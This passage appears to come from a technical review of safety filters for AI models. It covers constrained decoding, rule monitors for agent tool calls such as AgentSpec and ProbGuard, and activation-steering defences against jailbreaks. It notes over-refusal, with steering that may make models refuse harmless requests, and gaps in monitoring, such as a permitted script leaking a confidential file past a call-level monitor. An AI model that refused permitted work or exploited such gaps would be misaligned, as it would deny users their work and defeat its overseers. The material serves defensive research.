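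With r tokens left, the filter sets the probability of every token that does not lead into L(r − 1) to zero.

If the automaton is in L(r), at least one token leads into L(r − 1), and the filter permits only tokens that do. The filter therefore always has a token to permit, and after the last token the automaton is in L(0), so the text obeys the rule.

This is forward invariance in the full sense, and the states outside L(r) are the backward reachable tube. It holds for any language model and any prompt because the proof does not depend on the model's probabilities. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so there is always a permitted token to draw. However, many programs keep only the few most probable tokens before sampling. If they do this before the filter acts, they may remove every permitted token, and the guarantee then fails.

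Bracket matching shows why the backward computation is necessary. Suppose a text has exactly six tokens, and each is an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the letter x. The automaton's state is the number of open brackets, and only 0 is accepting. One token closes at most one bracket, so L(r) contains the states with at most r open brackets. After "(x(x", two brackets are open and two tokens are left. A third opening bracket would be legal without the length limit, but here it would leave three brackets to close with one token. Another x would leave two, so the filter permits only the closing bracket.

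This is the same situation as the car 30 m from the wall, with open brackets in place of speed and remaining tokens in place of distance. The function h = tokens left − open brackets works as a barrier function with γ = 0. Closing a bracket reduces both numbers by one, so h stays constant, as it did when the car braked fully.

Without a length limit, brackets can nest to any depth, and a filter with a fixed number of states cannot count them. Programming languages and data formats such as JSON allow this nesting, so filters for them use a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for building text from nested parts, and a parser that keeps a stack of whatever is still open. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that existing grammar filters mask a token if no completion of the resulting text would be grammatical. This check doesn't limit the length of the completion,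 so it would pass the third bracket above, and an output limit could then cut the text off with brackets still open. Adding the limit to the rule fixes this. Zhang and colleagues point out that once length is bounded, a finite automaton can express any rule about the text, although it may need a very large number of states.

Most of the computation is needed because tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. One token may close two brackets, and another may contain only the first half of a keyword. For each parser state, the filter has to determine which of tens of thousands of tokens are allowed. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) made the offline part of this work 17.71 times faster than earlier methods in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, without slowing down the masking.

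The proof covers only the form of the text. A filter can guarantee that a payment order is valid JSON with a positive amount and an account number of the right length, but the amount may still be wrong and the account may belong to a fraudster. A filter can also enforce a ban on a word exactly, but the model can still use a synonym.

### What masking does to the model's choices

Masking also changes how likely the model is to produce each text that obeys the rule. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The model would end the text validly 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

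| Token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | After masking | After correct conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

A valid ending exists after both tokens, so the mask allows both, and A keeps its probability of 0.9, which is too high. If the model writes 1,000 texts without a filter, 900 begin with A, and 9 of those are valid. The other 100 begin with B, and 90 of those are valid. So only 9 of the 99 valid texts, or about 9%, begin with A. With masking, 90% do, because the mask forces the model into endings after A that it would hardly ever have chosen.

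Miyaoka and Inoue's smallest-change theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to one token at a time. The change is zero for this first token, but over the whole text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own distribution is at least 4.16 under masking, compared with −ln 0.099 = 2.31 under correct conditioning.

Throwing away invalid texts gives the right distribution but wastes nine texts in ten here, and nearly all of them under a strict rule. To get the same result token by token, a filter needs the probability c(text) that the model, left to itself, would continue a given text to a valid end. The correct probability of the next token t is then proportional to

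P(t) · c(text ⊕ t).

Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. Masking amounts to replacing every c above zero with 1.

A filter meant to control only the format can make a model much worse at following instructions. One experiment used a small grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, complied about 90% of the time without a filter and only 30% with the grammar mask. The model starts with 0 or 1 about equally often, and once it has written a 0, the mask forces it to write 00000, which doesn't end in 1.

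Their remedy, ASAp, begins as ordinary masking and learns from its own samples. After generating each text, it works back from the last token to the first, adding up the probability that the mask removed. This gives an upper bound on c for every beginning it has tried. After ASAp produces 00000, for example, its estimate of the valid probability following an initial 0 drops, so it samples that digit less often. Park and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true c, but the proof requires unlimited samples, so it offers little to a user who wants only one answer.

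Zhang and colleagues avoid repeated sampling with a stand-in for the language model. Their system, Ctrl-G, first trains a hidden Markov model on the language model's output. This is a much simpler statistical model that passes through a limited number of unobserved conditions, each with its own token probabilities. (These have nothing to do with the hidden states of a transformer.) Let q(z, s, r) be the probability that the rule will end up satisfied if the Markov model is in condition z, the automaton is in state s, and r tokens remain. With none left, q is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. Before that,

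q(z, s, r) = sum over z′ of P(z′ | z) · [ sum over tokens t of P(t | z′) · q(z′, s after t, r − 1) ].

This computation has the same structure as that of L(r), but it takes an average where the computation of L(r) checks for at least one token. Ctrl-G multiplies each token's probability by the resulting estimate of c. The running time grows with the length of the text, the number of transitions in the automaton and the square of the number of conditions. An engineer can change the rule without retraining anything.

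Errors in the stand-in Markov model affect only how natural the text is. The rule still holds in every case, because a token after which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state gets an estimate of exactly zero. In a benchmark where GPT2-large had to write a sentence containing three to five given words, Ctrl-G satisfied the constraint 100% of the time, compared with 47% for FUDGE, an earlier method that steers with a neural classifier. When a sentence has to end with "in the park", a pure mask leaves the earlier text unconstrained and then attaches the phrase to the end, whereas Ctrl-G wrote about a man and a woman walking in the park, so the phrase fit the sentence.

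### Newer estimates of future validity

Work from 2025 and 2026 has measured the distortion on newer models and found ways to reduce it with less computation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. The check is known to preserve the main model's distribution exactly. Nie and colleagues prove that if a mask has already changed that distribution, the check preserves the distorted version.

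Total variation distance measures the distortion as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For strings of 16 brackets nested at most three deep, written by the model Qwen3-8B, the distance between masking and correct conditioning was 0.996. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. The bracket figure is extreme partly because Qwen3-8B without constraints would produce a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. Correct conditioning then means matching the model's distribution over those rare strings, and it is not obvious that anyone wants that. The JSON figures are closer to ordinary use.

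A computer can calculate c almost exactly for brackets and other rules with a manageable number of valid texts. In a second measurement on the same bracket strings, calculating c this way reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.014, whereas looking one token ahead reduced it only to 0.359. Nie and colleagues prove that computing c for context-free grammars in general is #P-hard, even for a language model that ignores context. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult puzzle.

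So practical systems have to estimate c, and Nie and colleagues also prove how accurate the estimate must be. If it is off by at most e for every token, and the average of c over the permitted tokens is a, then the distance from the correct distribution is at most e/(a − e). In the example with A and B, a is 0.099, so an error of 0.01 can shift the probabilities by at most about 0.11. If a were 0.02, the bound for the same error would be 1, which rules nothing out. The estimate has to be most accurate where valid endings are rare, which is also where masking does the most harm.

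In August 2026, Özgü, Wu and colleagues proposed a way to estimate whether the model will go on to a valid ending that takes little compute. Their paper, *The Parser Already Knows*, uses the fact that the parser that computes the mask already tracks which parts of the grammar are still open. They trained a small network to make the prediction from this information and the candidate token, using data from 1,000 texts per grammar. On problems that ask for short logical formulas, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the method's output from the correct distribution was up to 113 times lower than that of masking and up to 235 times lower than that of ASAp. They stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar because running it to convergence was infeasible, so the second figure compares against ASAp before it converged, which is probably how people would use it. The network only reweights tokens that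 the mask permits, so the rule is still enforced exactly.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) addresses the same problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that revise a sample repeatedly until its distribution approaches the desired one. Training can also change the model so that the mask has less to correct. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a model to fit a grammar without example answers, using a frozen copy of the model to measure how well the output matches the input. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved greedy decoding under a mask by 9.8 points on average and added no overhead to generation. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G during training to steer a model towards chosen patterns of reasoning.

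### When the tokens move a robot

Some robots are controlled by transformers that output actions such as "move forward" and "turn left" as tokens. A filter can mask these actions in the same way, but the rules are about places rather than tokens. In *SafeDec*, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language that combines measurements with words such as "always" and "until". A rule might require a robot to always stay outside certain zones, to avoid one region until it has visited another, or never to return to a region it has left.

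For each candidate action, SafeDec predicts the robot's next position and checks whether the path up to that point would break the rule. The hard version sets the probability of actions that would break the rule to zero. A soft version computes how far each path is from breaking the rule and raises the scores of actions whose paths are farther from doing so, so risky actions become less likely but remain possible.

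Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions in simulated homes on three navigation models, with 200 episodes for each combination of model and rule. They also tested a conventional safety filter that replaces a violating action with a default one such as turning on the spot. Averaged over the three models and three of the rules, the results were:

| Method | Episodes that obeyed the rule | Tasks completed |
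|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Default action on predicted violation | 100% | 71.3% |
| Hard masking | 100% | 73.9% |
| Soft reweighting | 91.6% | 78.4% |

The robots completed slightly more tasks with hard masking than with the conventional filter, because masking uses the model's second choice while the filter substitutes a fixed action. Both methods lowered the task success rate by seven to ten percentage points.

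Kapoor and colleagues say the guarantee holds "under assumed dynamics". SafeDec predicts positions with a unicycle model, which describes the robot by its position and heading and lets it roll forward or turn. Rule satisfaction fell only a little when they added random errors of 1 cm and 1 degree per step, but these errors were small, at 5% of a forward step and about 3% of a turn. The filter also needs the locations of the robot and the forbidden zones, which it was given in the simulation.

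The unicycle model also has no momentum, so checking one step ahead is enough. A robot that can stop instantly always has a safe action, because turning on the spot keeps it out of any zone it is not already in. For a heavier or faster machine, a one-step check could miss danger, as it does for the car at 30 m.

A formula can also fail to express what its author meant. In SELP, a system by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, a language model translates the user's instructions into temporal logic, and constrained decoding makes a language model's robot plan obey the resulting formula. To catch mistranslations, SELP generates several formulas, groups those that are logically equivalent and picks one from the largest group. The plan provably satisfies that formula, but choosing the formula by vote doesn't guarantee that it matches the user's instructions.

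Two papers apply the ideas about future validity to robots. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) handles a richer class of time-dependent rules and derives a formula for the smallest change to the action probabilities that achieves a chosen level of satisfaction. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) addresses "safe dead ends", actions that break no rule but leave the robot unable to finish its task safely. Its method weights each action by the probability that the robot's own policy would go on to finish the task safely. This probability is c with the physical world included.

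Nobody can compute this quantity exactly while a robot is moving, so the VICS-G system approximates it for a few candidate actions, and only when an alarm indicates trouble. In one episode, a robot looking for an apple kept retrying a blocked path and failed, with a safety cost of 23. It gave up early with SafeDec's soft reweighting, at a safety cost of 3, but found the apple with VICS-G, at a safety cost of 11. Across six test settings, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept task success within 2.5 percentage points of the unfiltered policy's. It offers no guarantee for the executed action, because it does not examine a dead end that fails to set off the alarm.

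### Rules for tool calls

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that send email or run code. An automaton can read a sequence of tool calls as easily as a sequence of tokens. Suppose a company's agent must not send anything to outsiders after opening a confidential file. The automaton needs only two states, "not opened" and "opened", and the software that executes the calls blocks any message to outsiders in the second state.

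This software can refuse every call if necessary, which is its equivalent of full braking. If every call passes through it, the order of calls follows the rule regardless of what the model generates or what an attacker has written into its prompt. But the automaton tracks only the calls, not their effects. If the agent may also run Python code, a permitted script could send the confidential file without a separate call for the automaton to check.

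*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, one or more conditions, and a response. In the introductory example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. Conditions can use the user's request and the whole history of the run, including earlier calls.

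AgentSpec works with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and checks the rules before each action, after each observation and when the agent finishes. Wang and colleagues tested it in three domains:

- **Code.** An agent received 750 instructions to write risky programs, in 25 categories. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, and inspection showed that the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. Without those two categories the rate is 333 of 364, or 91%. The human inspectors then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.
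- **Household robots.** In a simulated home, the share of hazardous instructions that the agent carried out fell to zero in all ten categories, from as much as 79% for breaking and dropping things. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- **Driving.** In eight scenarios in which the Apollo driving system had broken traffic law, it complied in every run once the rules were active. Apollo is a mixture of neural networks and hand-written logic and does not use a language model.

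Evaluating the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25 seconds, and about 1 millisecond for the household agent, whose runs averaged 10 seconds. Asking a user or a language model takes longer.

The software applies each rule exactly as written, so its protection depends on how well the rule's condition identifies danger. One rule stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. It prevented 96 hazards, but it depends on the list. For code, the conditions search a program's source for signs of danger, and they flagged only 3 of 25 programs that leak secrets through side channels. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the zeros for the household robot show that rules can stop dangers identified in advance.

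Writing rules for every danger by hand is a lot of work, so OpenAI's o1, a language model, also wrote some. For the household agent, 95.6% of the actions that o1's rules blocked were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Some rules were too broad, including one that banned all pouring, and another did not cover the danger of putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

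### Estimating the probability of a violation

Checking only the next action can be too late to prevent a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first released as Pro2Guard) describes a household agent that puts water on to boil and then goes to fetch a parcel. The agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Neither leaving nor any single minute away breaks this rule, but the risk of breaking it rises the longer the agent stays away.

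ProbGuard describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. These counts give the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, which standard software uses to compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

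This probability describes how likely the agent is to avoid failure if it keeps behaving as it has so far, whereas a safe set depends on the best actions available. The probability may be more useful for an agent that nobody can force to take those actions, but it is a forecast and does not rule out failure.

The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
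|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold made it very safe but nearly useless. The warning worked better, but the model can ignore it, so this version of ProbGuard does not enforce any rules.

In driving scenarios, ProbGuard predicted every violation before it happened, by up to 38.66 seconds. The longest warnings came at a threshold of 0.7, where it also raised false alarms in all the safe drives used for comparison. At 0.5, it raised them in 75% of those drives. It raised none only at 0.3, where the warnings ranged from 15.84 seconds down to a hundredth of a second, which is too short to be useful. Each check took about 100 milliseconds for driving. For the household agent, storing the probabilities in advance reduced the time from 430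 to less than 50 milliseconds.

The 2026 version of the paper, for the software engineering conference ASE, includes a formal guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe will be within a chosen error of the true probability, at a chosen confidence level. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires between 185 and 1,016 runs per driving scenario and between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks. The experiments used 30 runs in each case, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the results above, as Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

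The other premise is that the chosen facts contain everything relevant to what the agent will do next, and more runs would not remove it. If the facts record only the stove, the kitchen and the time, an agent that plans to return to the stove in five minutes is in the same state as one that has forgotten about it. The chain gives both the same probability of a fire, and the error bound does not cover this mistake.

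## Can a model's hidden states be steered to stay in a safe region?

A filter can exactly enforce a rule that someone can write down. Nobody can write a grammar of harmful answers, so filters against them rely on learned classifiers, as CBF-LLM did for tone. Several newer designs move the classifier and the intervention inside the network. They read the hidden state z at some layer and change it before the model chooses its next token.

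The language model already computes the hidden state z, so a small classifier can evaluate it without a second language model. Because z is continuous, a filter can shift it slightly in any direction, whereas CBF-LLM could only keep or remove whole tokens. The safe region is the set of vectors z with h(z) ≥ 0.

### Flat boundaries

The simplest region lies on one side of a flat boundary, with h(z) = b − w·z, where a linear classifier supplies the direction w and the threshold b. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) built LiSeCo on such boundaries in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* and tested it on avoiding toxic text. When a state lands on the wrong side, the smallest shift that brings it back has a closed form:

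shift = h(z) · w / ‖w‖² if h(z) < 0, and no shift otherwise.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the barrier is h(z) = 1 − z₁. The state (1.4, 0.2) has h = −0.4, so the shift is (−0.4, 0), which moves the state to the boundary at (1, 0.2). This takes very little computation, and the shifted state satisfies the classifier by construction. But the guarantee covers only the classifier at that layer. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that LiSeCo corrects each layer independently, without calculating what later layers will do to the shift.

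*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) presents SaP, which uses a polytope, a region with several flat faces. SaP learns the faces from hidden states of answers labelled safe or unsafe. The papers on BarrierSteer and BRT-Align, a filter that tries to predict unsafe completions, both compare their methods with SaP.

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system, BarrierSteer, with SaP. In the SaP configuration it tests, an encoder expands z into 16,384 numbers, most of them zero, and 30 faces bound the safe region in that space. If z violates a face, SaP searches for a replacement z′ with 100 steps of gradient descent, minimising the distance from z to z′ plus a penalty for every violated face. The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so z′ may still be outside the region when the search stops.

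On Gemma-2-9B, SaP reduced the success rate of standard jailbreak attacks from 19.5% to 8.0%. When Tran and colleagues varied the penalty weight from 1 to 20, the rate stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%, so pushing harder towards the same region did not help. They attribute the remaining failures to the region's flat faces and the difficulty of the search. These figures may differ from SaP's originally published results because they come from a rival team and a strict test. The harmful requests in that test differ from those used in training.

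### How BarrierSteer learns its boundary

BarrierSteer replaces the flat faces with neural networks. Each barrier h_k is a five-layer network that turns the hidden state at layer 20 into one number. BarrierSteer uses four barriers by default, and a state counts as safe when all four outputs are at or above 0.

To get training data, Tran and colleagues ran nine attack methods on each language model, using 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. HarmBench's classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and every token of the answer received that label. This produced about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model. The share labelled unsafe was 54% for Ministral-8B but under 4% for Llama-2-7B, which refused far more often.

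The training loss has one part for safe states and one for unsafe states:

loss = sum over safe z of [ sum over k of max(0, −h_k(z)) ] + c · sum over unsafe z of max(0, min over k of h_k(z) + m).

The weight c sets how much missed unsafe states count, and m is a margin. Suppose two barriers have values 0.3 and −0.1 at some state. If the state is safe, the loss is 0.1, because the second barrier wrongly excludes it. If it is unsafe and m = 0.5, the loss is 0.4 times c, because the lowest barrier value should be −0.5 or less. One barrier is enough to exclude an unsafe state, so different barriers can cover different kinds of harm.

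Tran and colleagues label every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, even though the answer may begin with "Here is" or a harmless paragraph. They justify this by pointing out that the hidden state at each token also carries information about the request and all the text so far. But an early token's label depends on how the answer turned out later, so the network learns to forecast the outcome from the request and the opening words, and the barrier measures that forecast. This could be useful because the filter can act before any harmful content appears.

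The network may learn the wrong distinction. All the training prompts were attacks, so the safe answers were probably mostly refusals, while the unsafe answers complied. A network can separate these by detecting compliance in general, and steering away from compliance would make the model refuse harmless requests too. The results at high steering strengths, described below, fit this explanation but don't prove it.

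### One steering step

Let z_prev be the hidden state at the previous token and z the one the model has just computed. If every barrier is at or above 0, BarrierSteer leaves z alone. Otherwise it looks for the step u closest to the model's own step, z − z_prev, that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − (z − z_prev)‖² subject to ∇h_k(z)·u + α · h_k(z) ≥ 0 for every k.

Here ∇h_k(z) is the gradient, which points in the direction in which h_k rises fastest, and α is a positive number that sets the steering strength. The program then replaces z with z_prev + u.

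With h(z) = 1 − z₁ again, let z_prev = (0.5, 0), z = (1.4, 0.2) and α = 0.5. The model's own step is (0.9, 0.2). Since h(z) = −0.4 and the gradient is (−1, 0), the condition becomes −u₁ − 0.2 ≥ 0, so u₁ can be at most −0.2. The permitted step closest to the model's own is (−0.2, 0.2), and the steered state is (0.3, 0.2).

LiSeCo's formula would have moved the state only to the boundary, (1, 0.2). BarrierSteer moves it 1.1 units instead of 0.4, because it computes the required rate of change at z but takes the step from z_prev. This also makes α less important than it seems. Even with α = 0.001, the steered state would be (0.4996, 0.2), since the condition cancels all movement towards the unsafe side. That may be why α = 0.001 was enough to cut the success rate of standard attacks on Qwen2-1.5B from 23.9% to 0.2%.

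If the previous state was also unsafe, one step may not reach the safe region, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. For example, from z_prev = (1.4, 0), with the same z and α, the steered state is (1.2, 0.2), which is still outside the region.

BarrierSteer corrects a hidden state only after it has left the safe set, whereas a barrier filter for a car slows the car as it nears a wall. Acting late is less risky here than in a car, because a program can move the state back before the model picks a token. But BarrierSteer never applies the gradual restriction inside the safe set that distinguishes a barrier condition from a simple check.

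### A system that offers no resistance

Tran and colleagues prove that their update keeps a safe state safe and makes the violation of an unsafe state shrink exponentially. The theorem holds "under the local dynamics", and these dynamics are

rate of change of z = u.

Steering here assumes that the control input can move the hidden state in any direction. In the car example, distance to the wall failed as a control barrier function because brakes have limits, but it would qualify if the driver could set the car's velocity freely at every moment. Under the same assumption, almost any smooth classifier is a control barrier function, provided its gradient doesn't vanish where the filter needs it. The training loss therefore has no term for how one hidden state leads to the next.

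The equation in the theorem describes a vector that stays where the filter puts it, which is a poor description of a real transformer. After the filter shifts the vector at layer 20, the later layers, which make up more than half of Gemma-2-9B's 42, transform it before it affects the token probabilities. At the next token, the model computes layer 20 afresh from the text and from earlier layers, which the shift did not touch. The shift can therefore affect the next layer-20 state only by changing which token the model chooses. If the model would have chosen the same token without steering, the next layer-20 state is exactly the same too.

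In the abstract, Tran and colleagues describe BarrierSteer's guarantees as "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property". In an appendix, they say that BarrierSteer does not give a worst-case guarantee, because the training data cover only a tiny part of all possible texts and because later layers can still produce unsafe text from a hidden state that the classifier accepts.

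### Merging many barriers

Solving the quadratic program becomes slow with many barriers, so BarrierSteer merges them into one smooth function:

B(z) = −(1/κ) · ln( sum over k of exp(−κ · h_k(z)) ).

B is never larger than the smallest h_k, so B ≥ 0 implies that every barrier is satisfied. The parameter κ controls how closely B approximates the minimum. For barrier values of 0.2 and 0.5, B is 0.195 at κ = 10 but −0.354 at κ = 1, so with a small κ, a state can count as unsafe even though it satisfies both barriers.

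With only one constraint, the quadratic program has a closed-form solution:

u = (z − z_prev) + s · ∇B / ‖∇B‖², where s = max(0, −∇B·(z − z_prev) − α · B).

The number s is how far the model's own step falls short of the condition. In the example above, s is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

The merging rule should let an engineer train barriers separately and combine them later. Tran and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B with 14 barriers, one for each risk category in WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts. Without steering, 22.8% of answers were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, even though most test prompts belonged to other categories. The merged barrier reduced it to 0.9%.

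The last figure comes from κ = 0.01, where B is approximately the average of the 14 barrier values minus ln(14)/0.01, or 264. The training loss does not push barrier values into the hundreds, so B is probably far below 0 for every state, including safe ones. Whenever any single barrier triggers the filter, the filter then pushes as though the violation were enormous. At κ = 50, B stays within about 0.05 of the smallest barrier value and so represents all 14 constraints faithfully, but the harmful rate was 7.6%, worse than the average for a single barrier.

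So the good result seems to come from pushing the hidden states much harder, in a direction averaged over all the barriers, rather than from satisfying 14 constraints at once. The experiment measured only the share of harmful answers, not how many harmless requests the model refused at this setting or whether its answers still made sense.

### Attacks, usefulness and speed

The main experiment used 80 harmful requests that were not in the barriers' training data, with the same nine attack methods. The table also gives the share of harmless questions refused and the scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. All figures are percentages.

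| Model | Steering | Standard attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 19.5 | 28.0 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| | SaP | 8.0 | 33.3 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.0 | 32.0 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 51.2 | 20.4 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| | SaP | 23.9 | 15.6 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.8 | 21.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 6.1 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 20.9 |
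| | SaP | 6.9 | 38.7 | 46.6 | 20.9 |
| | BarrierSteer | 1.3 | 43.4 | 46.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 23.9 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| | SaP | 5.4 | 29.5 | 55.7 | 12.6 |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.7 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminated successful standard attacks on all four models, usually with little loss in performance. The exception was Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score, which fell by half. The score fell about as much with SaP and two simpler steering methods, and it was no better at BarrierSteer's weakest setting, so the cause may be something in their shared test set-up.

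The same HarmBench classifier supplied the training labels and graded the answers. The barriers therefore learned to predict that classifier's judgements, and its mistakes would affect both training and testing. The results on new requests show that the barriers generalise, but results from an independent grader would be more convincing.

The curved boundary and the steering rule both seem to help. In the test with 14 risk categories, replacing the neural networks with linear classifiers raised the harmful rate from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues tried using the learned barrier only to detect when to apply a fixed change to the hidden state. Attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time when the change added a vector and 12.5% when it removed a direction, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer. The adaptive correction worked better than a fixed one here, but the experiment doesn't show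 whether the barrier inequality is needed, because it didn't test a plain shift to the same curved boundary.

The paper reports that BarrierSteer steers 58 to 79 times faster than SaP. On one H200 GPU with Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer took 2.40 milliseconds per steered token, while SaP took 139.97 milliseconds with one gradient step and 190.67 with 100. The 99 extra steps added only about 51 milliseconds, so most of SaP's time went to something other than repeated gradient descent. A better implementation might close much of the gap.

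The ratio also counts only steering time at the tokens that needed steering. Generating answers to one full set of test requests took 35.3 seconds without steering, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP. In total generation time, BarrierSteer is therefore 2.6 times faster than SaP and adds 12% to the unsteered time. Merging helps most when there are many barriers. With 60 barriers, the merged version took 8.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 275 for the full quadratic program.

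### Correcting an error that persists through the layers

Other researchers have kept more of the network's behaviour in their equations, but they steer the hidden states towards a target rather than keeping them in a safe region. They treat each layer as a time step.

Ordinary activation steering averages the hidden states at layer k for each of two sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones. It uses the difference between the averages, r(k), as the vector to add. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, point out that this is a proportional controller, whose correction is proportional to the present error. Such controllers are known to be able to settle short of their target. For example, a cruise control that opens the throttle in proportion to the speed shortfall settles below the set speed on a hill, because the throttle would close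 if there were no shortfall.

In their model, the average error changes from layer to layer according to

r(k+1) = A(k) · (r(k) − u(k)) + w(k).

The matrix A(k) describes how layer k transforms small changes, and the disturbance w(k) contains everything the linear description leaves out. For example, in one dimension with A = 1, w = 1 and u = 0.5 · r, the error r settles at 2, where the correction removes 1 at every layer and the disturbance adds 1 back.

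The classical remedy is a PID controller, which adds an integral and a derivative term:

u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · [sum of r(j) over earlier layers j] + K_d · [r(k) − r(k−1)].

The integral term grows as long as an error persists, until it cancels the disturbance. It tends to overshoot, and the derivative term damps the overshoot by reacting to how fast the error is changing.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that under a constant disturbance, proportional steering leaves a lasting error that grows in proportion to the disturbance. With suitably small gains, adding an integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that a steering vector can reach through A(k), but no controller of this kind can remove the rest. Adding a suitable derivative term preserves this result and does not increase the first overshoot.

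These theorems describe an error that settles over many steps, while a language model has only a few dozen layers. In tests on a randomly initialised 150-layer network and the trained model Qwen2.5-3B, the error fell to nearly zero with the integral term and stayed above zero without it. The error is also an average over prompts, so it can be zero while individual texts lie far from the target in opposite directions. The result is therefore weak evidence about any particular answer.

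On 1,000 prompts likely to draw toxic continuations, PID steering reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama-3-8B, according to a toxicity classifier. The best earlier method reached 0.68% and 1.21%. With a language model as the judge, toxicity under PID steering was higher, at 2.9% and 4.4%, but still lower than under any other method tested. PID steering also lowered MMLU scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points.

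The advantage didn't hold up well in later tests by Skifstad and colleagues. On Gemma-2-2B, PID steering left 0.86% of outputs toxic, compared with 0.50% for the simpler method it builds on. On Llama-3-8B, the two methods were practically equal. On Qwen-2.5-14B, 3.52% of outputs were toxic with PID steering and 3.26% with no steering.

Skifstad and colleagues also question whether this is feedback in the usual sense. The program calculates the steering vectors in advance from the two sets of prompts, then adds the same vectors to the hidden states for every text. Feedback in the usual sense would adjust the vectors in response to the current hidden states.

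### Planning with a model of each layer

Their own method, Activation-LQR, measures the hidden state of the text at hand and uses a model of how each layer will respond. Let v_k be the direction from undesired to desired text at layer k, scaled to length 1, and μ_k the distance between the two averages. The number v_k·z_k measures how strongly the desired feature is present, and its target is λ · μ_k, where the user chooses the strength λ. The controller adds

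u_k = (λ · μ_k − v_k·z_k) · K_k v_k.

If the text already meets the target, the bracket is zero and the controller adds nothing.

The matrices K_k come from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from the 1960s. For each layer, the program computes the Jacobian A_k, the matrix of first-order responses, around an average desired text. It then works backwards from the last layer to find the inputs that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs.

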